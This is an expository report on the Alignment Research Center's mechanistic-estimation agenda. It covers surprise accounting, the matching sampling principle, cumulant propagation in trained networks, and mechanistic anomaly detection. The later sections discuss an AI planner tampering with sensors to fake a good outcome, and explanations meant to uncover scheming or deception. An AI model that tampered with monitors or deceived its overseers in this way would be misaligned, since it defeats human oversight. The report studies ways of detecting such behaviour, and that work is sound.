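The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the difference between deduction and sampling with a function of n bits. Suppose a simple argument from independence gives an estimate of 0 for the function's average output, but the function returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for n = 20. It counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for all the others, because nothing about the function's structure connects them to the tested inputs. If the function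 always returns 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation for this, and a mechanistic estimator should return 1 only when given that explanation.

This makes the mechanistic estimate far worse than sampling whenever the explanation is missing. The reason for accepting this is that sampling can show that something is true but not why. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, puts the rule roughly as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, and applies it to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, for example, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they are correlated in general. By this standard, the contest estimator whose corrections relied on sampled inputs was not mechanistic.

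Winer associates a second, probably weaker property with the word "mechanistic". In this sense, a mechanistic method breaks a computation into pieces that are too simple to be harmful individually and cannot combine to mislead the estimator. Examining one neuron at a time doesn't achieve this, because a network's behaviour depends on how its neurons interact. Many of ARC's algorithms instead write the estimate as a sum of terms that are uncorrelated as far as the available information shows. Winer acknowledges that these properties don't amount to a definition. ARC's rough test, which it describes as not entirely correct, is whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling.

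### Counting surprise in bits

Even a mechanistic estimate may be a poor explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score that measures both how much an explanation assumes and how much it leaves unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. An explanation is better when the total of the two parts is lower.

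ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible input combinations could equally well have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

| Facts in the explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
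| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second row assumes that the two halves are independent and each TRUE half the time, so the OR gate would output TRUE with probability 3/4. The third row adds a correlation between the halves. Their NOT gates follow a matching pattern, which implies a correlation of −1/8 and raises the probability to 0.75 + 0.25/8 = 0.781. Checking the pattern takes 15 bits, one for each of 15 pairs of positions, and lowers the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, so the correlation is barely worth including.

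The final row adds the fact that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Together with the NOT gates, this makes each half the exact opposite of the other, so their correlation is −1 and the circuit must always output TRUE. These last seven bits remove all of the remaining 91. A search that added only terms with a large immediate benefit would have rejected the NOT gates and might never have found the full explanation.

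Computing a correlation in a network adds little surprise to an explanation if the value is typical of random weights. At width 256, a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value between two first-layer neurons would arise by chance in only about one pair in 10¹⁷, so relying on one adds about 56 bits of surprise. The explanation is worthwhile only if it reduces the surprise of the network's behaviour by more than that.

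The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies the same score to small trained networks. It treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, and counts the network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. One network has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The explanation predicts this rate almost exactly, using the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), comparisons between pairs of coefficients (4 bits) and two near-equalities between coefficients, each accurate to one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). ARC thinks the 40-bit total plausibly matches the optimization, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

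### The matching sampling principle

Counting surprise is difficult for larger networks, so ARC mostly uses a simpler standard: whether an estimate is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. A first version of the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that this is always possible, states that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation no longer than roughly the list of weights, such that for any tolerance ε:

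1. the estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
2. its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs;
3. it is mechanistic.

The "explanation" is the advice the estimator receives, such as a list of correlations to track. The first version has a loophole, because the advice could state the average output. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context c. The advice must be fixed before c is drawn at random, and the estimator must find the average output over x for that c. With a context of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ such averages, far too many for the advice to list. The second condition then applies to the error averaged over contexts.

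For the random networks earlier in the report, the context is the whole set of weights, and there are no learned parameters and therefore no advice. The explanation of a random network's average output is just the general rule applied to its weights. ARC compares this result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction, with training as the much harder inductive step.

ARC argues for the principle with the example of a circuit with 100 input bits. Assuming independence gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference too large to be chance if all the inputs matter. One possible reason is that gates share inputs, in which case the advice can specify the resulting correlations. Another is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the output happens to equal 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 possible combinations. The advice then only needs to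 include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases.

The same example shows why ARC doesn't expect to beat sampling every time. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the cases and assume an average of 0.5 for the rest. If the outputs are otherwise like coin flips, its mean squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, which isn't a dramatic improvement. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure. The principle requires only that suitable advice exist, so ARC also has a version in which a second algorithm builds the advice during training, in about the time training takes.

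### A stronger conjecture fails

Nobody can prove or refute the principle as it stands, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC worked for about six months on a stronger conjecture that might have supplied a formal substitute. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported the outcome on 4 December 2026 in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*.

The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite cumulative squared error. Sampling's is infinite, because its mean squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The mechanistic estimator's error would therefore fall slightly faster than sampling's. The advantage would be only logarithmic, but it would have been useful because researchers, or AI systems working for them, could have looked for estimators with this purely formal property and hoped that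 the ones they found would be mechanistic.

Hilton and colleagues found estimators with a finite total for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, the result of multiplying and summing random tensors, and the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations. The covariance result holds even for the worst possible choice of operations.

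Just as Hilton and colleagues were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, and ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample passes a state through many layers of random maps, with progressively larger groups of inputs sharing the same map. Strictly, it refutes a version of the conjecture that counts queries to a random function. The main conjecture counts computation instead, and refuting it may require also assuming that certain problems are hard, but Hilton and colleagues consider it very likely false. They are confident that the counterexample reveals a fundamental obstacle rather than a flaw in the conjecture's wording.

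The matching sampling principle could still hold, because a method can match sampling without beating it. The estimators for the particular problems are still valid. Hilton and colleagues regard the result as only a small setback for the principle, but a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal substitute for it. Even if the conjecture had been true, it would not have settled what "mechanistic" means, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which are not mechanistic, often have the same advantage over sampling. ARC no longer prioritizes this line of research.

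### Proofs and best guesses

A formal proof doesn't depend on what anyone means by "mechanistic". In work supported by ARC, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but the longest proof. The shortest proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least zero. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure are shorter for the same tightness, which supports the idea that a short proof is a good explanation.

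However, the limits got looser as the proofs got shorter, and ARC considers such proofs unworkable for large networks. A proof has to allow for every possible interaction, including those that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose 256 small errors, each +0.01 or −0.01, add up in a neuron. If the signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.16, but a proof that can't rule out a pattern in the signs has to allow for 2.56. Often no one knows how to prove that there is no pattern, just as no one has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

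A heuristic estimate assumes there is no pattern until someone finds one. For the same transformer, heuristic estimates from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits did. According to ARC's *Research update*, some behaviours of large networks can have short heuristic arguments even though they have no short proofs. But the conclusions of heuristic arguments are always open to revision. If the network turned out to contain a correlation like the one among the three signs, a proof would still hold, but a heuristic estimate that left it out could be completely wrong.

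### Objections

An expansion with millions of terms gives people no understanding in the usual sense. ARC accepts this. It expects explanations to be as large as the networks and possibly as incomprehensible, and it wants an algorithm to read them. Such explanations are enough to estimate how often a network fails, but not to judge whether it produces its outputs for good reasons.

Human understanding doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. ARC also studied a network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. Researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute, then extended the idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. They still could not estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, partly because most of the other neurons are more densely connected. ARC therefore considers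 the explanation incomplete.

A second objection is that a method can predict a number accurately without explaining it. The context and the ban on sampling are meant to exclude the obvious ways of doing this, and ARC averages errors over many networks because a single estimate can be right by luck. Surprise accounting addresses the objection more directly, because an explanation that merely lists the results takes as many bits as it saves. ARC does accept such a list if nothing shorter exists, for instance when a network has memorized unrelated facts. But ARC mainly judges methods by comparing them with sampling, and that standard relies solely on the undefined word "mechanistic" to exclude accurate methods that explain nothing.

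A truncated series can also be accurate because its errors cancel, as some errors did in ARC's contest. Christiano and colleagues expected that valid arguments would sometimes make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. Proving that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the original estimate was closer.

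That is bad luck, which averages out over many problems. In the contest, the errors cancelled in a similar way in many networks, so they were predictable. An estimator that satisfied the principle of unpredictable errors would have corrected them. Some contestants fitted constants that reduced such errors but did not explain them. Checking the estimated means and covariances at every layer, not only the final average, would reveal this kind of cancellation.

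*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises a different problem. An explanation of limited size can't include everything, so there must be some way to choose which facts to include. ARC plans to weight facts by importance when scoring explanations, and to let an algorithm build the explanation piece by piece within a fixed amount of computation. Matolcsi argues that choosing what to include is crucial for explaining anything interesting, that it seems extremely hard, and that nobody knows how to do it. For random planes, the symmetry of the remaining computation determines which terms to keep, but ARC has no comparable rule for trained weights.

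## Trained networks and the correlations that training creates

In a wide random network, high-order cumulants are small because the weights are independent of the activations they multiply, so most of each sum cancels. Training adjusts the weights in response to those activations, so the terms may no longer cancel. ARC expects that particular high-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network. If so, an algorithm that ranks terms by order may drop important ones.

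### How training can enlarge a small cumulant

Suppose a layer has 256 activations. The activation at neuron s is the sum of its own independent Gaussian noise, with variance 1, and aₛY/16, where aₛ is +1 or −1 and Y is a quantity shared by all the neurons, with variance 1 and third cumulant 1. The shared quantity is hard to detect in any small group of neurons. The covariance of two different activations is only 1/256 in size, well below the 1/16 typical of a random network of this width, and the joint third cumulant of three different activations is 1/4,096 in size.

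Now take a neuron in the next layer whose weights wₛ are all +1/16 or −1/16. The third cumulant of its total is

κ₃(Z) = (Σₛ wₛaₛ)³ / 4,096.

If the weights have random signs, the sum is typically about 1 in size and κ₃ is about 0.0002. If training gives every weight the same sign as aₛ, the sum is 16, κ₃ is 1, and the neuron receives all of Y plus noise.

Lining up the signs multiplies Y's contribution to the cumulant of order r by about 16ʳ, which is 256 at order two, 4,096 at order three and 65,536 at order four. Trained weights can therefore enlarge high orders more than low ones, which cancels the advantage that low orders have in a random network. Even if the aligned part makes up only a quarter of the squared length of the weights, κ₃ is 0.125, about 500 times its typical random value.

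Tracking third-order cumulants would be enough here, but Y could instead have a third cumulant of zero and a large fourth or sixth cumulant. So no fixed K is enough for every trained network. The example doesn't show how often gradient descent produces such cases, which is an empirical question.

### Training a network on an estimate

Cumulant propagation can be run on a partly trained network, and Wu and colleagues did so by using its estimates to train one, a method they call mechanistic training. The estimates are differentiable functions of the weights, so gradient descent can minimize an estimated loss as it would a measured one. The method is mainly attractive for dangerous events so rare that ordinary training never samples one, because an estimate could still include their effect.

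Their test was distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. The teacher was a random ReLU network with 4 hidden layers of width 16, and the student had 4 hidden layers of width 8. Both had 16 inputs and 16 outputs. If A is one of the teacher's outputs and B is the student's version of it, the loss for that output is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

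The K = 2 algorithm estimates every term on the right. Wu and colleagues stacked the two networks into one, with no weights between the halves, and gave both halves the same input. This shared input makes their outputs correlated.

For comparison, they trained a second student by ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 36 random inputs per step, which takes about as much computation per step as the mechanistic estimate. Each student trained for 256 steps at its own tuned learning rate. Mechanistic distillation worked well but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Both students learned more than the teacher's average outputs, since matching only those averages would have left a loss of about 0.23.

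Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. Second, the two methods make different kinds of errors. A loss measured on 36 random inputs is noisy but right on average, and since each step draws new inputs, much of the noise cancels over many steps. The mechanistic estimate has no noise, but its bias changes only as the weights change, so its errors can add up. Gradient descent might even lower the estimate by finding weights for which it is too low.

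The network was small and the training run short, so the experiment gives little evidence of how fast the estimates deteriorate. The idea was also not entirely new. Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues had already used the cumulants of each class of images to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits.

### A trained second layer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made its first serious attempt at trained weights with a network that has n₀ inputs, one hidden layer with a very large number n₁ of neurons, and one output neuron with its own activation function. The hidden neurons' incoming weights are random, and training changes only the output weights v. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC asks for an estimate of the network's average output that is as good as sampling for every possible v.

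The total that reaches the output neuron is

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ is the list of weights into hidden neuron i. Cumulant propagation would track the low-order cumulants of the hidden activations, but for a badly chosen v these need not be the largest contributions. ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial of high degree in the inputs. In the Hermite basis, the coefficients of degree d form an array with d indices:

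S_d[j₁, …, j_d] = Σᵢ vᵢ hᵢ(d) wᵢⱼ₁ ⋯ wᵢⱼ_d.

ARC denotes these arrays by the Hebrew letter shin. The formula shows how training can increase the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃x₄, which is a sum of n₁ terms, one for each hidden neuron. If the output weights vᵢ have random signs, the terms mostly cancel and their sum grows like √n₁, but if training gives each vᵢ the sign that makes its term positive, the sum grows like n₁. With a million hidden neurons and output weights of equal size, choosing the signs this way makes the coefficient about 400 times larger.

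The arrays determine every cumulant of f(x). To find the k-th cumulant, one takes k of the arrays, in any combination of degrees, and joins each index of one array to an index of another. Joining two indices, called a tensor contraction, means setting them equal and summing over their values. As in the cluster expansion, only connected arrangements contribute. The cumulants of f(x) and the Hermite coefficients of the final activation function then give the average output.

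A purely quadratic f makes this concrete. Its only array is a matrix S₂, and the third cumulant comes from three copies joined in a ring:

κ₃ = Σ S₂[j,k] S₂[k,l] S₂[l,j].

Suppose there are 100 inputs and f has variance 1. Then κ₃ is 0.28 if S₂ stretches all 100 directions equally, and 2.8 if it stretches only one. The variance is the same in both cases, so the difference in κ₃ comes from how concentrated the matrix is.

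The method therefore has two parts, computing the arrays and adding up the contractions. For the first part, ARC supplies the arrays as advice, which is allowed to be about as long as the list of trained weights. ARC finds that the necessary arrays fit within this limit as long as the estimate only has to match sampling with fewer than n₁ samples. With 100 inputs, all the coefficients up to degree three come to 176,851 numbers, while degree four alone adds 4.4 million. ARC also believes that an algorithm could learn the arrays alongside gradient descent.

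The second part remained unsolved when ARC described the work in November 2025. The sum has infinitely many terms. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to approximate the sum by brute force, but a layer that is only large needs a faster method. ARC was looking for efficient ways to compute the contractions and for early signs that a term is negligible. A term can be large only if every array in it can stretch some direction strongly, so the algorithm can abandon a calculation as soon as it reaches an array that can't. It then checks the size of each term instead of ranking terms by order.

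ARC was unsure whether a finished algorithm would beat sampling in practice, since it would probably be complicated. The setting also excludes deeper networks, hidden layers of ordinary width, and training in both layers, which remain open problems.

### Structure, randomness and advice

For trained networks in general, Wu and colleagues propose treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, plus a random part. They take the idea from Tao's work on primes. In the example with the shared quantity Y, the structured part is the list of signs aₛ. An estimator given those 256 signs as advice could track the cumulants of the single combination Σₛ aₛXₛ and treat everything else as it would in a random network. Without the signs, it would have to track every third-order cumulant to find the same effect.

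ARC plans to build the advice by updating it a little with each gradient step, so that it records structure as training creates it, but ARC has not found a rule for making these updates.

Watching training may also reveal structure that can't be found by inspecting the finished weights. Winer points out that most cryptographers believe programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If someone obfuscated a network's weights in this way, no practical analysis of them could find the structure, but a record of the training might still contain it.

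That record may include facts that the estimator can't check. For example, a training algorithm might draw 1,000 random settings of the weights and keep the one with the highest average output. That output will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but nothing in the structure of the chosen setting explains why. An algorithm with access to the selection process can report this fact but can't supply a short proof of it. ARC accepts that the estimator will use such facts without proof, because the intended guarantee concerns average accuracy over the randomness of training. Requiring proof would mean multiplying the time allowed to the estimator by roughly the number of parameters.

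One of ARC's ideas is that the advice could be a shorter description of the trained weights, which the estimator would use in place of the original weights. ARC hopes that an estimator that works for random weights also works for any weights that have no shorter efficient description. If training has added structure that would make the estimator inaccurate, that structure should also make a shorter description possible.

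ARC no longer thinks this works quite as stated. Suppose a network begins by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its own weights. The result could follow a simple pattern even though the weights look random. The useful advice would then be a compressed description of the result, which may not help reconstruct the weights.

Winer's version allows for several descriptions at once. The game-playing network AlphaZero learned without any human games, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce all its weights. That description is very short but takes an enormous amount of computation to use. Longer descriptions could be faster to use, and the advice might be a series of them. Winer admits that these thoughts are half-baked and that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial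 problem of this type. He writes that good toy examples would be a big win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

### What an explanation may take for granted

GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, and nothing inside the network explains those events. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi called such facts empirical regularities, which an explanation has to accept as given. But an explanation would be useless for finding deception if it also accepted as given that a model behaves well whenever it is asked to. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may accept.

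He also worried about explaining too much. A network might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without containing any theory that connects them. A search for the best explanation could then use up its computation rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the network never used, and never reach the parts that matter for safety.

A reply in 2025 pointed out that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a network should memorize and which it should derive from something more general; minimizing the loss settles it. A suitable score for explanations might settle the question in the same way. Matolcsi objected that training only has to improve performance, whereas the explanation must reliably uncover scheming even when scheming is irrelevant to performance, without wasting effort on countless other irrelevant things.

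By 2026 ARC had changed its position, according to a later reply on the same page by a researcher who had returned to ARC. It had once been prepared to accept some logical facts as brute regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept brute facts only about data from an unknown source. It has also stopped fitting explanations to particular questions, so nobody has to decide which behaviours deserve one. Instead, the advice should describe all the structure that training put into the weights, and the estimator should work out the unstructured details as it gets more computing time.

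ARC's new position answers Matolcsi's objection, but it commits ARC to more than before. The reply acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. The new position is also easier to test, because if ARC fails to explain a network whose task and inputs are exactly defined, it can't attribute the failure to unexplained facts about the world.

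### Very small trained networks

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of such networks. They are recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next larger one it had studied in depth was the 432-parameter network whose explanation it considers incomplete.

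Both networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A network with d hidden neurons reads a list of n numbers one at a time, and it has d + d² + nd parameters. The 32-parameter network has 4 neurons and reads 3 numbers, so its ReLUs switch on or off 12 times in a complete run. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads 10 numbers, so its ReLUs switch on or off 160 times. Both networks also apply the same weights at every step, and ARC has no general method for networks that do this, even when the weights are random.

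ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling on the 432-parameter network and most of the other large ones in the collection. ARC's public contest used random networks because, according to Hilton and colleagues, good methods for trained networks are hard to design even at tiny sizes.

Later in 2026, Paul Christiano became ARC's executive director. In the comments on his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He describes the research as resting on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he thinks is less than 50% likely to be right, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that gradient descent could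 find explanations for what it has produced.

One commenter claims to have explained the 432-parameter network completely. In this account, the network makes mistakes only when two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close together, and adding up these near-ties gives an accuracy of 0.953019, which exactly matches the sampled accuracy. The code is private. The match is not strong evidence by itself, because sorting the errors found in a sample into categories would produce the same match without being a mechanistic estimate.

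### Real inputs and the order of learning

In practice, networks receive text and images, not Gaussian noise. One could define the inputs exactly by having a second network generate them from random numbers, but that network would have learned from real data and would need an explanation too. Matolcsi adds that some behaviour depends on things outside the network. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works.

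ARC's answer is to learn a model of the data and the environment by ordinary machine learning, and then to explain mechanistically what the network does given that model. ARC wants the learned facts to be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes only a few parameters to represent, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts should rule it out. Winer defends treating data and weights differently by arguing that training has optimized the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature in that way.

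In simple cases, learning the distribution first also makes better use of the data. Suppose that inputs come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and the goal is to estimate the probability that an input exceeds 3. One method is to observe T inputs and calculate the fraction that exceed 3. Another is to estimate the mean from the same inputs and calculate the probability from that. For large T, both mean squared errors are proportional to 1/T, but the second method's is about 70 times smaller. This advantage depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian, and ARC has spent very little time on realistic distributions.

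Anyone explaining a trained network this way has to choose which facts about the data to model, ideally roughly the facts that the network itself has learned. Research on the order in which networks learn is relevant to this choice. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first rely on low-order statistics of their inputs, such as means and covariances, and use higher-order ones only later in training. Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested networks on artificial data that matched the real data only in its low-order statistics. The networks did well on this data early in training but later lost this ability. Belrose and colleagues also found signs of the same order of learning in language models.

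These studies concern correlations among the inputs, whereas cumulant propagation has to follow correlations that the weights and activation functions create. The studies therefore don't show that low-order cumulants are enough to describe a network early in training. In ARC's problems, the inputs are Gaussian, so the network itself produces every cumulant above order two. Even a neuron that uses only the covariance of its inputs can produce large ones. For example, the earlier neuron that separated two classes by their covariance applied the activation function z + 0.5z² to a total whose variance was 1.1 for one class. If that total is Gaussian, the third cumulant of the neuron's activation for that class is about 5.

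## Which correlations separate normal from anomalous mechanisms

The estimates so far are all averages over many inputs. ARC also hopes to use explanations on single inputs, to check whether a network produced a particular output in its usual way. An output is a mechanistic anomaly if it arises for a different reason than similar outputs do on a trusted set, which is a set of inputs on which people take the network's behaviour to be normal.

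The problem comes from ARC's early work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to reveal information that it has but its outputs don't show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras, so that the prediction looks good whatever is really happening, even if the model contains enough information to reveal the tampering.

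In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed detecting anomalies by looking at the reasons for a prediction. In its main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture does not change, but the usual explanation no longer holds.

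ARC has no working algorithm for this. According to *Returning to ARC*, it has spent little time on the idea recently, because finding explanations at all is probably the harder problem.

### From an explanation to a test

The proposed test has five steps:

1. Express the behaviour as a number f(x), such as 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera and 0 if not.
2. Collect a trusted set on which the behaviour has an acceptable cause. Here, the diamond must really be in the vault whenever it appears on camera.
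3. Find an explanation of f on the trusted set, such as a list of correlations.
4. For a new input x*, work out how much of the difference between f(x*) and the trusted average the explanation accounts for.
5. If it accounts for too little, flag x*.

In the notation for heuristic estimators, this means finding arguments Π that give an accurate estimate of f on the trusted set, then checking whether G(f(x*) | Π) is accurate too.

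Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, this test flags unusual processing. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC gave the example of a network that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any it has received before. If it adds them with the same algorithm, the test should not flag them. Conversely, an ordinary-looking input can be a mechanistic anomaly. For example, when a character in a story gives a wrong answer, the language model writing the story may lack the right answer, or it may have the right answer but represent the character as not knowing it.

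### Two sensors

Let D be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not, with equal probability. A camera and a pressure plate have readings A and B, each 1 if the sensor reports a diamond and 0 otherwise. If the readings were independent, both would be 1 a quarter of the time. With perfect sensors, A = B = D, so both are 1 half the time and their covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

Now suppose someone has tampered with both sensors so that they follow a signal T, which is also 1 half the time but is independent of the diamond. Then A = B = T, and the covariance is again 0.25. The higher joint cumulants of A and B are also unchanged, because the readings have the same joint distribution as before. An expansion in the outputs alone therefore can't separate the two cases at any order.

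The difference appears when D enters the calculation. The law of total covariance splits the covariance into two parts:

Cov(A, B) = E[Cov(A, B | D)] + Cov(E[A | D], E[B | D]).

The first part is the average covariance that remains once D is fixed. The second arises because the averages of both readings change with D.

| Case | Covariance of the readings | Left when D is fixed | Due to changes in D |
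|---|---|---|---|
| both sensors respond to the diamond | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| both sensors follow the false signal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Since D has only two values, the part due to D equals Cov(A, D)Cov(B, D)/Var(D). A second-order expansion is therefore enough if it includes D.

In a network, D would be an internal variable, such as a combination of activations that represents the diamond. The K = 2 algorithm tracks covariances only within a layer, so to compare an early internal variable with the outputs, it would have to copy that variable forward as an extra neuron.

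One of ARC's suggested test cases uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. In the training examples, whenever a sensor at position (75, 75) detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after a sensor at (25, 25), a small moving pattern called a glider has travelled from one to the other. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings by arriving at the right times. The cells near (50, 50), halfway between the two detections, distinguish these cases.

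*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) studies a similar problem in measured data. An odd pressure reading in an industrial plant may mean a faulty sensor or a real change in pressure. A real change affects everything that depends on the pressure, while a fault affects only the reading. If nothing else in the data depends on the pressure, and faults and real changes produce the same range of readings, the data can't separate them. This supports keeping correlations with further variables.

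The method also favors explanations with few separate failures. If both sensors report a diamond, one real diamond is a simpler explanation than two faults. This makes sense for accidents but could be misleading for deliberate tampering.

### Judging a single input

A covariance is an average over many inputs, so it isn't obvious what it means for two sensors to be correlated on one input. Xu addresses this by explaining the product AB, which is 1 when both sensors report a diamond.

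Suppose that each sensor has a 3 percent chance of a false alarm when the diamond is missing, independently of the other. Write N_A and N_B for these false alarms, each 1 if it occurs and 0 if not. Then

A = D + (1 − D)N_A

B = D + (1 − D)N_B

AB = D + (1 − D)N_A N_B.

The first term of AB averages 0.5, and the second averages 0.5 × 0.03² = 0.00045. An explanation that assumes false alarms never coincide omits the second term and still accounts for 99.91 percent of the average. But if someone sets off both false alarms, the omitted term makes up all of AB on that input. Xu considers such a mismatch between the average and a new input suspicious.

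This test alone would also flag a diamond that is safe for a new reason. For example, the trusted set might contain no attempted thefts, and the AI system might now stop a thief by building a wall. Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but accepts any reason for its being in the vault. He therefore also requires the explanation to account for each sensor separately on the new input, but for as little of the agreement between sensors as possible.

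If the wall has saved the diamond, the explanation must include the link from the wall to the diamond to account for either sensor's reading. It must also include the link from the diamond to the agreement between the sensors, because nearly all the agreement in the trusted set depends on that link. Together, these links explain why the sensors agree on the new input. With tampering, each false alarm explains its own sensor's reading, and the explanation can leave out the product of the two false alarms. The agreement is then unexplained, so the test flags the input.

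Xu illustrates this with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall, and the fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors. A search for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors would choose the last two levers, for $2. With the extra condition, it would have to build the wall, for $3.

Filan objected that a single plan to deceive could be the common cause of both false readings. Xu replied that the explanation would have to describe how the plan affected each sensor, and that these steps would still be separate, though he was not sure how accurate this answer was.

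### A rare jump

A single variable can show the problem. Let X = Z + J, where Z is a standard Gaussian and J is an independent jump that equals 10 with probability 1 in 10,000 and is otherwise 0. Christiano and colleagues point out that the cumulants of independent variables add, so each cumulant of X is the sum of those of Z and J. The r-th cumulant of J is close to 10ʳ/10,000.

| Order | Gaussian alone | Added by the jump |
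|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 |

The jump hardly affects most averages. If X is the total of a ReLU neuron, the jump raises the mean activation from 0.3989 to 0.3999, about a quarter of one percent. Yet on the one input in 10,000 where it occurs, it supplies nearly all of X. A trusted set of 1,000 inputs has a 90 percent chance of containing no jump.

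An explanation based on a standard Gaussian gives values of 10 or more a probability of about 10⁻²³, so a jump is an extreme anomaly. If the explanation includes the jump, that probability rises to about 1 in 20,000, and the same input is merely uncommon. Whether the input counts as an anomaly therefore depends on terms that barely affect the average.

Adding the jump's cumulants one order at a time doesn't work well either. A Gaussian with the mean and variance of X gives a mean activation of 0.401. Including terms up to order four lowers the estimate to 0.385, and including those up to order six raises it to 0.547. The terms are large, but they nearly cancel in the true answer. Representing the jump by its size and probability is more accurate and much simpler than representing it by its cumulants.

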